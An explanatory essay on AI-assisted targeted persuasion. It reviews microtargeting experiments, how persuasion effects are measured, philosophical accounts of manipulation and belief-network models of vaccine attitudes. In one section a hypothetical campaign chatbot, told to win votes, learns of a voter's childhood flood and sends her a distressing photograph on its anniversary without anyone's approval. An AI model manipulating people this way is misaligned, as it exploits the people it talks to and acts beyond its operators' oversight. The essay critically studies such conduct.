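# Targeted persuasion with AI models of belief: how it works, what it achieves, and its ethics

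## What targeted persuasion is and what AI adds to it

Targeted persuasion is the attempt to change a person's mind with a message fitted to what the persuader knows about that person. Suppose two residents, Anna and Tom, oppose their city's plan to put police cameras on the streets. Anna expects the police to keep the footage for years and use it for other purposes. Tom isn't worried about privacy, but he thinks cameras do nothing to reduce crime and cost too much. If campaigners for the plan know only that Anna and Tom oppose it, they will probably send both the same leaflet. If they also know why, they can send Anna the rules on deleting footage and Tom the figures on solved burglaries.

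*Functional Attitude Theory* (Carpenter, Boster and Andrews) traces targeted persuasion to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where the orator has to learn how souls differ before he can persuade them. Psychologists now call it personalised persuasion, which *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) defines as fitting a message's content to one person's preferences, needs and motivations. The target is the person whose belief the persuader wants to change. Tailoring means choosing or writing a message to fit what the persuader knows about the target, and microtargeting is tailoring that uses personal data to reach narrow groups or single people, usually in politics. All of this can be honest argument or manipulation, which is influence that wrongs its target by misusing how they form judgements.

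Some evidence suggests that the fit between a message and its audience matters. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies in which a moral appeal was more persuasive than a non-moral one for people who held their view on moral grounds, and less persuasive for people who did not.

### Estimating, predicting, writing

To treat Anna and Tom differently, the campaign has to estimate what each believes and why, predict which message would persuade each of them, write it, and deliver it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have cut the cost of some of these steps more than others.

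Estimating beliefs used to mean running surveys or training an algorithm to guess a trait from Facebook Likes, the wording of posts or card spending. The result was usually a coarse label, such as "extravert" or "liberal". A language model can extract Tom's separate claims about crime and cost from a paragraph in which he explains himself.

Predicting which ads would persuade which viewers took large experiments. To match video ads to individual viewers, the psychologist Ben Tappin and colleagues first had to test ads on more than 23,000 survey participants and train a machine-learning model on the results (MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). Theory would have been a poor substitute for this testing, because common theories of what makes an ad persuasive predicted little when Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade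 Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 of their own ads. Features that went with stronger ads in 2018 did not do so in 2020.

It is much less clear that AI has removed this expense. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write each message from a participant's personal details. The model's guess about what would appeal to, say, a religious graduate of sixty replaced the experiment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instead used human data. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Its predictions have a better basis than GPT-4's guesses, but someone had to collect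 the conversations. Other researchers test messages on simulated targets, which are computer models that stand in for people. This saves money only to the extent that the simulated targets react as the people would.

AI clearly makes persuasive messages cheaper to write. When people wrote every version by hand, a campaign could afford only a few versions for a few large groups. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports computing costs of about five cents for a whole persuasive conversation. Recruiting people through ads on Meta's platforms brought the total to $3.68. The paper follows an older account of persuasion in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and cheaper writing does little to get messages to voters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)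 likewise notes that distributing content often costs more than generating it. It also notes that many companies have begun to place sponsored content inside AI chats, where the audience is already present.

In a live chat, the chatbot can combine these steps by asking Tom why he objects, reading his answer and adjusting its next message. Jacob Teeny told Kellogg Insight, in *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), that people would struggle to make such adjustments on the fly, even in a one-to-one conversation.

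### Where the information comes from

According to Kellogg Insight's summary, Teeny and Sandra Matz's framework covers data from surveys and from the traces people leave online. Chatbot conversations may now be another source.

One way to learn people's reasons is to ask them in a survey. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated a policy and explained their rating in a text box, and in some conditions the model also received details such as age, education, party and how much the issue mattered to them. But surveys only cover people who agree to answer. Online traces cover far more people, but the reason behind a click has to be guessed. Tom's visit to a page about council spending would look the same whether he supported or opposed the cameras.

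Chatbot conversations have some of the strengths of both. People write to chatbots at length, sometimes as they would to a confidant, so they volunteer their reasons without needing a questionnaire. Teeny also points out that a chatbot could prompt users to reveal information useful to advertisers.

### Belief history and belief structure

Anna's distrust of the police may have begun when an officer misused her brother's records, or when a friend convinced her not to trust them. The experiences, sources and people that led her to the belief make up her belief history. Her belief structure is the set of other beliefs that now support her opposition or count against it, whatever their origin. Two people can have the same belief structure but completely different histories. Someone can also forget where a belief came from and keep holding it for reasons picked up since.

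Most existing AI tools model the structure, although public discussion often assumes that they reconstruct the history. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) gives an example close to the camera case, from interviews about urban surveillance. One answer was that surveillance aids investigations with more transparency, which reduces crime and makes the public safer. Another was that people worry less about privacy if they know what happens to their data. The method turns these answers into a diagram with arrows from transparency to the crime rate and to privacy, and from the crime rate to public safety. In a diagram like this, called a belief network, beliefs are points joined by links, and numbers show how strong each link is.

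In *HugAgent* (2025), which also builds networks from interviews, an arrow means that the interviewee thinks one thing influences another. The arrows don't show when, or from whom, the interviewee got that belief. *Articulating lay theories through graphical models* (Powell, Weisman and Markman, 2018) builds its network of beliefs about vaccination from survey answers, so that network too describes what respondents thought when they answered.

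The term "attitude roots" adds to the confusion because it suggests origins. In James R. Martin's summary of their work, the psychologists Hornsey and Fielding use it for the fears, ideologies, worldviews and vested interests beneath surface attitudes such as climate scepticism. These keep the attitude in place today, so they are much nearer to structure than to history.

The structure of a person's beliefs may be enough to choose an argument. If Anna's objection rests on how long the police keep footage, a strict deletion rule is relevant to it however she came to worry. The history of her beliefs would add information such as whose word she takes. If a friend convinced her in the first place, who makes the argument could matter more than the argument itself.

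Even the structure is hard to get right, because a tool usually has to work from the reasons people state when asked why they hold a belief. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang in which participants' drawings of what causes what predicted neither their choices nor the beliefs they had stated in answer to a list of separate questions. Those answers did predict their choices well, so the problem may be with having people draw their beliefs rather than with asking about them. But the number of questions needed soon becomes unmanageable as the network grows.

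### How researchers measure persuasion

*Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (Albarracín and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes between beliefs, attitudes and behaviours. A belief is a judgement of how probable something is, such as Tom's view that cameras do not cut crime. An attitude is an evaluation, such as his dislike of the camera scheme. A behaviour is something a person does, such as signing a petition against the scheme. Researchers often use these terms loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues write of influence over beliefs, but their participants rated their agreement with political opinions, which is closer to an attitude.

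In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers assign them at random either to a persuasive message or to a control group that gets none, and everyone then rates the statement again. Here are invented figures for the camera scheme, with 1,000 people in each group:

| Group | Average support before | Average support after | Effect against control |
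|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no persuasive message) | 40 | 41 | none |
| Message tailored to the wrong reason | 40 | 44 | 3 |
| Best untailored message | 40 | 47 | 6 |
| Message tailored to the person's own reason | 40 | 48 | 7 |

Support in the control group rose by a point with no message at all, perhaps because of that week's news or because people answer a question differently the second time. The total effect of the tailored message is therefore 7 points, not 8. Because random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, researchers can compare the groups' final ratings directly. The earlier ratings mainly make the estimate more precise.

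The seven-point effect is an estimate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for where people started, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5.7 to 8.3. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

The tailoring effect, by contrast, is how much more a tailored message persuades than the best comparable untailored one. In the table, it is 1 point (48 minus 47), with an interval from about −0.3 to 2.3. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the tailored message works, but doesn't show whether the tailoring contributed anything. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 7,000 people per group. Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants across three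 experiments, estimated the effect of personalisation to within about 0.2 points.

The choice of comparison can also make tailoring look better than it is. The tailored message beats the one tailored to the wrong reason by 4 points, but 3 of those come from the harm done by the bad match. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder argue in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (2025) that studies commonly confuse the benefit of matching with the harm of mismatching. Hackenburg and Margetts avoided this by testing correctly tailored, wrongly tailored and untailored messages side by side, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) makes the same comparison for appeals to donate to charity.

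Studies also define "best untailored message" differently. Tappin's team used the ad that had done best in the earlier round of testing, which is hard to beat. Hackenburg and Margetts used whatever GPT-4 wrote without personal details. In a conversation, a chatbot with no personal data on Tom can still respond to what he types, so comparing chatbots with and without such data measures what the data add to a conversation that may already be partly tailored.

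Researchers use "percentage point" both for a one-point shift in the average rating on a 0–100 scale and for a change in the share of people who support something. Chen and colleagues report the second when they recode five-point answers as support or no support. If everyone warms slightly to the cameras, the average can rise by 6 points without anyone changing sides. Shifts on other scales have to be converted to percentage points first. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) convert shifts of 0.05 to 0.08 units into 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Relative figures can sound much larger than absolute ones. In the table, the tailored message is 17% more persuasive than the untailored one, a difference of one point.

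For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio. Say 40% of the control group would sign a petition for the cameras, so their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 50% of those who saw a message would sign, their odds are 1, and dividing 1 by 0.67 gives an odds ratio of 1.5. That is a gain of 10 percentage points, or 25% more signatures, not 50% more. From a starting level of 5%, the same odds ratio would lift support only to about 7.3%. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so a confidence interval that includes 1 is consistent with the message having no effect.

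Asking people how convincing they find a message is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on them. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such impressions, which, they point out, rarely track actual changes in attitude. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as distinct outcomes for a similar reason. A change in attitude measured a minute after the message may also fade, so Chen and colleagues asked again after five weeks and Hackenburg and colleagues after a month. Survey participants are paid to read the message, so their ratings show how people respond once they have read it, but not how many of its targets would have ignored it.

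## What separates persuasion from manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject, and coercion, which leaves the target no acceptable alternative. Many people would call it manipulation when a campaigner flatters, nags or frightens a voter, which is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Wearing a suit to a job interview is also neither, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what separates the two cases.

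An invented example makes their answers easier to compare. A town is about to vote on buying out its private water company, which also looks after the flood gates on the river. Ruth, one of the voters, distrusts the company. A campaigner for the buyout knows that her distrust dates from a flood that filled her home when she was eight. That is a fact about her belief history, and it suggests both what to write to her about and when. The campaigner could send Ruth any of these:

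- (a) accurate figures on how many flood gates the company has repaired, with a note that the campaign is writing to her because she once told a canvasser about the flood
- (b) the same figures without the note, so that Ruth can't tell why the campaign chose her
- (c) a photograph of a child's bedroom under brown water with the words "Vote yes", timed to arrive on the anniversary of the flood
- (d) a claim, which the campaigner knows to be false, that the company plans to abandon the gates

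### Bypassing reason

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. This idea explains why manipulation seems so unlike rational persuasion, and it fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising. If a message that flashed by too fast to notice could make people buy a drink, almost everyone would call it manipulation.

But very little influence works like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that even guilt trips and nagging leave the target able to deliberate. All four messages to Ruth do too. The lie in (d) depends on her reasoning, because she has to draw a sensible conclusion from a false premise. If bypassing reason means preventing the target from reasoning at all, none of the four is manipulation, which is hard to accept for (d).

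A looser version counts any influence that works by non-rational means as manipulation. That includes the photograph, but also graphic warnings about smoking and asking a child how she would feel if someone treated her the same way. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds ordinary testimony, since people often accept what a credible source tells them without reasoning it through. One possible reply is that emotions can be reasonable, as fear of a real flood risk surely is. But the account then needs a way to tell reasonable fears from unreasonable ones, which is close to the original problem of telling persuasion from manipulation.

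Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia entry discusses, thinks the manipulator exploits the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it. On this view, the campaigner deliberately interferes with Ruth's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This explains well why the lie is manipulative. It is less clear which reasons matter, since Ruth's financial interests, her moral duties and the evidence she has could support different choices.

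### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert in this sense if the target is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

This view is attractive because people can make allowances for an influence they know about. If Ruth realises that the campaign timed the photograph for the anniversary, she can discount her reaction. Otherwise, she may mistake a surge of old anger for a judgement about how the company performs today. The view also explains why data-driven advertising worries people, who see the advert but not the profile behind it. And it clearly separates manipulation from coercion, since a threat only works on someone who knows about it.

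It does need to specify what the target must be unaware of. Klenk lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and how someone produced the message, and notes that if being unaware of the last were enough, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. In (b), Ruth knows what the campaign wants and can check every figure. The only thing she doesn't know is why it chose her. That might matter if she would have read the leaflet more warily had she known that the campaign kept a note about her childhood. Even so, someone whose home once flooded has good reason to care about flood gates, so it isn't obvious that the campaign is exploiting a weakness.

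A more serious difficulty is that people also manipulate each other openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. The daughter sees exactly what he is doing but still cancels the trip. In another of Klenk's examples, an online marketer named Zaire starts seeing targeted adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore the adverts, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

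Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that if the daughter could not resist the guilt, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it excludes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which are familiar examples of what people commonly call manipulation. Some philosophers require only that manipulators hide their intentions, but that doesn't help much, because a teenager who nags for a new phone does so openly.

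Klenk also objects to requiring that the manipulator succeed in hiding the influence. Under that requirement, the campaigner would not have manipulated Ruth if she had spotted the trick with the anniversary, so the verdict would depend on how alert she was that morning. The obvious policy would then be to train voters to notice more, even though the campaign is at fault. Counting failed attempts as manipulation would solve this problem but would still leave out the open guilt trip. Covertness therefore seems to be a common way of manipulating people that makes resistance harder, but it is probably not a requirement.

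### Trickery and other mistakes

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* stresses that the relevant standards are the ones the influencer accepts, which lets Noggle avoid disputes about autonomy and rationality.

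Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello false beliefs, unfounded suspicions and excessive jealousy. A strength of Noggle's account is that it explains why all of these are manipulation. In the flood case, the lie is clearly manipulation on this account. Whether the photograph is manipulative depends on the actual risk of flooding. If the gates are failing and Ruth's street floods every few years, the photograph may raise her fear to a sensible level. If the company rebuilt the embankment decades ago and the street has been dry ever since, the same photograph will leave her more afraid than she should be.

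The campaigner might also be honestly mistaken about the risk. By Noggle's original standard, this isn't manipulation, because the campaigner is trying to give Ruth an accurate view. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which it depends on whether her fear is actually excessive.

Pressure is harder for this account to explain. Suppose Ruth's neighbours threaten to stop speaking to her unless she votes yes. She may understand her situation perfectly and give in anyway, without being tricked. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) therefore defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. He argues that people who give in to manipulative pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

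This would cover both trickery and pressure, but it isn't clear that everyone who gives in is weak-willed. Ruth might reasonably decide that one vote matters less than her friends. Another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, has challenged the claim about akrasia and doubts that manipulation has a strict definition. He thinks people call an influence manipulative when it resembles operating someone like a machine, and that this resemblance comes in degrees. *Manipulation: A Debate*, by De Marco and Davies, announces an exchange between the two philosophers, scheduled for September 2026 in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with comments from four other authors to follow in March 2027.

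### Indifference to reasons

A manipulator may not care whether the target ends up mistaken. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which can happen without bypassing or subverting the target's rationality. Under Klenk's similar definition, the manipulator wants the target to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it will reveal any reasons the target may have for doing so.

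The second condition concerns the method. A car seller may believe that a customer has every reason to buy and still manipulate her, if he would have used any pitch that closed the sale. The main advantage of this account is that it covers guilt trips, whether open or secret, and both pressure and lies.

On this account, (a) and (b) get the same verdict, because the verdict depends on why the campaigner sent the figures. Concealing the selection makes no difference in itself. Suppose the campaign tested several leaflets and would have sent Ruth a cartoon fish if the fish had won more votes. Then choosing the figures was manipulative, even with the honest note attached. This result is uncomfortable for the many campaigns that now choose adverts by experiment.

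Klenk's account also seems too strict. Ruth received accurate, relevant information and knew why she was getting it, so it would be odd to say that the campaign had manipulated her. Klenk can partly answer this by separating manipulative action from its effect on the target, so that the campaigner can act manipulatively without leaving Ruth worse off. Wearing a suit to an interview also seems to count as manipulation, since applicants do it to make an impression and not to reveal reasons. Such cases trouble Klenk less because he uses "manipulation" as a morally neutral word. He suspects, for instance, that parents' careless influence on young children is often permissible.

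### Reflective choice

In a 2016 definition that Klenk quotes, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. On this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree. The definition also gives plausible results for the first three messages, since the figures prompt Ruth to think about the company's record, while the photograph mostly prompts a reaction.

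But a passenger who shouts to warn a driver does nothing wrong, even though the shout gives the driver no time to reflect. Presumably a shout engages him "sufficiently" in an emergency, so the definition already contains a judgement about how much reflection people are owed. Klenk adds that people often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings they never examine.

A detailed lie poses the opposite problem, because Ruth might spend an evening reflecting on it. One answer is that lying is a separate wrong from manipulation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) lists lies alongside manipulation and paternalistic coercion, and gives similar reasons against all three.

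Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025) applies the idea to algorithms, deepfakes and dark patterns (interface designs that trick people into giving up time or money). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday concept. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for the legal right against manipulation he proposes.

### Why the accounts disagree about Ruth

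| Account | (a) Facts, openly explained | (b) Facts, selection concealed | (c) Photograph on the anniversary | (d) False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Possibly, if her ignorance makes a difference | Yes, unless she notices the timing | Yes |
| Trickery or mistake | No | No, unless the concealment misleads her | Yes, if her fear exceeds the risk | Yes |
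| Indifference to reasons | No, if the campaign wanted to show her a reason | Same as (a) | Yes, if the campaign only wanted a reaction | Yes |
| Reflective choice | No | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |

The accounts conflict because they depend on different facts. To judge (c), one needs to know whether Ruth noticed the date, how likely a flood is, or what the campaigner would have sent if the photograph had tested badly, and the photograph shows none of this.

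Message (b) matters most in practice, because ordinary targeted advertising seldom explains why it reached a particular person. On most accounts, this concealment alone isn't manipulation. It could become manipulation if the campaign made the leaflet look like a mailing to every household, because that might lead Ruth to believe, falsely, that the whole town was worried about the gates. The campaign may also have wronged her in other ways, for example by keeping a record of her childhood, but that is an objection to the targeting and would apply even if she never read the leaflet.

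Calling a message manipulative also doesn't settle whether sending it was wrong on balance. If an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, most people will think the interrogator did the right thing. A common view is that manipulation always or usually counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people often use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

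There are at least two explanations of what is wrong with manipulation. *Evaluating Manipulation* objects on Kantian grounds that manipulation deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy. It also objects on welfarist grounds that manipulation replaces the choices of people who usually know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who know less. For example, the campaigner knows about Ruth's flood but may not know that she can't afford a higher water bill.

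### Whether true statements can manipulate

Some older accounts treat manipulation as deception, but a person can deceive without saying anything false. Suppose the leaflet correctly says that the company has repaired four of its eleven flood gates but leaves out that the other seven passed inspection. Ruth will probably conclude that seven gates are broken.

True and complete information can also distort a decision by taking up too much of someone's attention. If the vote is mainly about water bills and the campaign sends Ruth accurate flood statistics every week, she may come to see it as a vote about floods. Noggle's standard for attention covers this case.

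Wording also affects what people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon has to put the figure some way, but the entry argues that choosing the wording deliberately can still be manipulative, which defenders of nudging sometimes deny. It gives the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

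The campaign likewise has to choose which facts to send Ruth, but that doesn't make every choice acceptable. Checking each sentence for accuracy would catch (d) but miss the leaflet about the four gates.

### Whether an AI system can manipulate

In another version of this case, the campaign replaces the campaigner with a chatbot and tells it to win yes votes. The chatbot learns about the flood from Ruth's replies and sends her the photograph on the anniversary. Nobody at the campaign knows about the flood or approved the message.

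If manipulation requires an intention to trick someone, and the chatbot has no intentions, then nobody manipulated Ruth. Klenk sees this as a serious gap in the trickery account. He also gives the more ordinary example of software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells most. The winning page may rely on a dark pattern, even though the owner only wanted more sales.

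Manipulation may not require full intention, even between people. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for the manipulator to aim at getting their way while being reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan can be manipulating them without consciously intending to.

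Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Others trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care over the methods their system might find. Klenk applies his account directly to the system by asking what an output is for. On this account, a "watch next" suggestion is manipulative if it serves to keep people watching and not to show them reasons to watch, whether or not anyone intended that.

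When Klenk wrote this, he thought that systems such as ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output towards goals like persuasion, but might in future. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have since built a system that does this, using a trained model to pick the candidate reply it predicts will persuade best. On Klenk's account, that selection is manipulative unless the system also selects for showing people reasons. This is a harsh verdict if the most persuasive reply is full of relevant facts. Klenk warns that his account could make generative AI manipulative by its nature, which would leave no way to tell acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

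The chatbot's lack of intentions may also make little difference to Ruth. Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that such systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions, even when they don't believe it does. A chatbot that seems worried about Ruth's safety may affect her much as a worried neighbour would.

The photograph can distort Ruth's judgement whoever or whatever chose it. Blame requires a person, though, and the best candidates here are the people who gave the chatbot a target and never checked how it was reaching it. The recklessness that Baron describes is enough to blame them.

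### Working definitions in AI research

Researchers who want to test or train AI systems need a working definition of manipulation before philosophers agree on one. Kenton and colleagues (2021), whose work on language agents Klenk discusses, combined several accounts and treated influence as manipulation if it bypasses rationality, tricks people or puts pressure on them. They reasoned that a broad definition is safer because it misses fewer cases, though they accepted that theirs might be too broad.

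A definition that combines the accounts also keeps their false positives. A smoking warning, for example, counts as manipulation if non-rational influence is enough on its own. The combined definition also doesn't explain what its parts have in common, which affects the choice of remedy. Telling Ruth why the campaign contacted her would address hidden influence, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from nagging her. Klenk criticises a 2022 list of AI risks by Weidinger and colleagues for not properly separating manipulation from deception, which could lead developers to think that an honest system can't manipulate.

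Automated checks for manipulation usually use only the text. "You promised to give it to me!" could be a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and Klenk doubts that a classifier can distinguish the two without information about why the speaker said it. Training a system on human ratings is also a problem because people are not very good at noticing manipulation, and the raters may define it differently from the researchers.

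Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to show this user relevant reasons. The chatbot might send Ruth the repair figures if asked to inform her, but the photograph if asked to win her vote. The difference would be a sign of indifference to her reasons. Researchers could measure this difference, but they would first have to decide what a good set of reasons for Ruth looks like, and a campaign could probably find a version of the leaflet that passes the test.

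Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. For AI developers, this would mean testing for false claims, concealed aims and emotional pressure separately and reporting a result for each, because a single manipulation score would not show which of the three was the problem.

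## Survey models of why people hold a belief

The campaigner who wrote to Ruth knew why she distrusted the water company because Ruth had told a canvasser. Most persuaders don't have this kind of information. They can instead survey many people about a range of related beliefs and use statistics to work out which beliefs depend on which. Researchers have tried this in some detail for vaccination, where the practical question is what to tell parents who are reluctant to vaccinate their children.

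Telling people that vaccines are safe has often failed to improve their attitudes to vaccination. American parents who read a refutation of the supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine believed in the link less afterwards, but those with the least favourable views of vaccines also became less willing to vaccinate a future child. Powell and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which reassurance about safety didn't change people's attitudes, but information about the dangers of the diseases improved them. Powell's team suspected that people's other beliefs led them to reject corrections of their fears about vaccines. For example, a parent who thinks drug companies have corrupted medical research has a reason to dismiss any study that finds vaccines safe.

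### Building a belief network

Powell and colleagues first listed 13 beliefs that might affect whether someone intends to vaccinate a child, drawing on earlier research, anti-vaccine websites and their own surveys of sceptics. Some were very general, such as a preference for natural over artificial things. Others concerned medicine or parenting, such as the view that parents know more about their children's health than medical experts do. The most specific were about vaccines, childhood diseases and the infant immune system. The choice of beliefs matters because the network can't include any that the researchers didn't ask about.

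They then wrote a scale for each belief and one for the intention to vaccinate, 14 in all. Each scale was a set of four to six statements on one theme, which participants rated from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). At least one statement in each set was worded in the opposite direction, so that people who agreed with everything wouldn't get an extreme score. The researchers paid 1,200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, $1.60 each to answer. They dropped 70 who failed an attention check, which left 1,130 people with 14 scores each.

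Next, structure-learning software searched the scores for direct links, meaning pairs of beliefs that still go together once all the other beliefs are taken into account. For example, parents who prefer natural things might be less willing to vaccinate only because they are more likely to think vaccines dangerous. Among parents who rate the danger equally, the preference would then make no difference to willingness, so the software would draw no link between preference and willingness. The researchers kept a link only if the probability that it existed was above 95%.

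The links also needed a direction, which the correlations sometimes suggest. For example, fear of additives and the belief that measles is rare might be unrelated in the whole sample, but each might make people less willing to vaccinate. Among the unwilling, someone who isn't afraid of additives is then more likely than average to think measles is rare, since something must have put them off. This pattern fits two arrows pointing into willingness, but not a chain that passes through willingness. Often, though, the same correlations fit an arrow in either direction.

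Powell and colleagues therefore assumed that general beliefs lead to specific ones, reasoning that abstract beliefs set people's expectations about concrete matters. They sorted the scales into worldviews, theories, claims and the intention to vaccinate, and barred any arrow from a more specific level to a more general one. For example, a preference for natural things could lead to a fear of additives, but not the reverse. This rule didn't settle the direction of three links in the final network, so the researchers set those directions arbitrarily.

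The researchers built the network from 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 226. For each of these people, they predicted each score from the other 13. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at r = .825 on average and accounted for 68.1% of the variation in them. Accuracy ranged from .304 to .899 across the scales. Predictions were better for beliefs in the middle of the network, such as the danger of vaccines, than for more distant ones, such as a general protectiveness towards children.

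This is a strong result for a survey, but the test was fairly easy. A persuader would rarely have a person's answers on 13 closely related subjects. Some of the scales also overlap in meaning. For example, saying that vaccines contain toxic additives is close to saying that they are dangerous.

The network did help explain why one belief had almost no correlation with the intention to vaccinate (r = −.097). Some parents believe that a baby's immune system can only cope with so much at once, and the researchers had hoped to promote vaccination by correcting this. In the network, the belief is connected to the intention by two opposing routes. People who hold it are more likely to think that vaccines strain the immune system, which counts against vaccinating, but also that childhood diseases are severe, which counts in favour.

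In a linear network like this one, the predicted effect along a route is the product of its links, and the effects of separate routes add up, so opposite effects can cancel out. In an invented example, the links on the route through strain and danger are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4, so raising the belief by one point lowers the intention by 0.1. The links on the route through severity are 0.4 and 0.25, so the same change raises the intention by 0.1. Correcting the misconception would then leave the average parent as willing as before, although it might sway parents for whom one route matters more than the other.

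### Experiments and simulations

Powell and colleagues wrote that the value of their model would depend on experiments. In 2023 they followed up with five survey studies of 3,196 people in total. They used the model to accurately predict how people would revise their beliefs after an educational message, and to design a new message that improved attitudes to vaccination. They also used it to interpret how beliefs changed during the 2019 measles outbreaks.

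This is better evidence than the 2018 test because the researchers changed people's beliefs instead of only predicting their answers. It supports using such a model to find a belief worth addressing. To test whether the model finds the best one, researchers would also have to write equally good messages about beliefs it ranks lower and see whether those messages do worse.

*Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents' endorsement of COVID vaccines for children* (Weisman and Gibson, 2025) later applied the same method to a different vaccine. The study recruited 1,700 American parents, with similar numbers of Democrats, Republicans and people who were neither, and analysed answers from 1,524 of them. The main outcome was whether participants would advise a friend with a first child to have the child vaccinated. Parents' scores on this measure had a correlation of 0.61 with whether their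 own children had ever had a COVID vaccine. The final network had 32 links between 13 scales. For participants held out for testing, its predictions correlated with their actual answers at r = 0.84 and accounted for 70% of the variation.

Weisman and Gibson then simulated what would happen if a message shifted each belief by the same amount. The largest predicted gains came from convincing parents that COVID vaccines work, both for the child and for the community. Changing beliefs about how dangerous COVID is for children made little difference. But in the 2023 work on measles and similar diseases, addressing the severity of the disease was effective. A network built for one vaccine may therefore not show which beliefs to address for another.

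Nobody in the study received a message, so these predictions still need to be tested in an experiment. They also depend partly on chance, because the direction of six links was undetermined and the researchers chose it at random. One of these links joins the two leading candidates, the belief that the vaccine is effective and the belief that it benefits the community. Whichever belief the model treats as influencing the other, a message about that belief has a larger predicted effect because it changes both. Weisman and Gibson suspect that some parents don't distinguish much between the two beliefs.

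### Choosing which belief to address

The simulation shifted every belief equally, but some beliefs are much easier to change than others. An example by the writer Zack M. Davis, with made-up numbers, shows why this matters. Let C be a parent's willingness to vaccinate against measles, A the belief that the vaccine is safe, and B the belief that measles is dangerous. Suppose that

C = 0.7A + 0.3B

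Safety counts for more than twice as much as danger here. But suppose a health authority can pay either for a campaign that raises A by 0.1 or for one that raises B by 0.3, because people are easier to convince about the disease than about the vaccine. The safety campaign would raise willingness by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the measles campaign by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The authority should talk about measles. (Davis's own concern was that the sum comes out the same whether or not the beliefs are true.)

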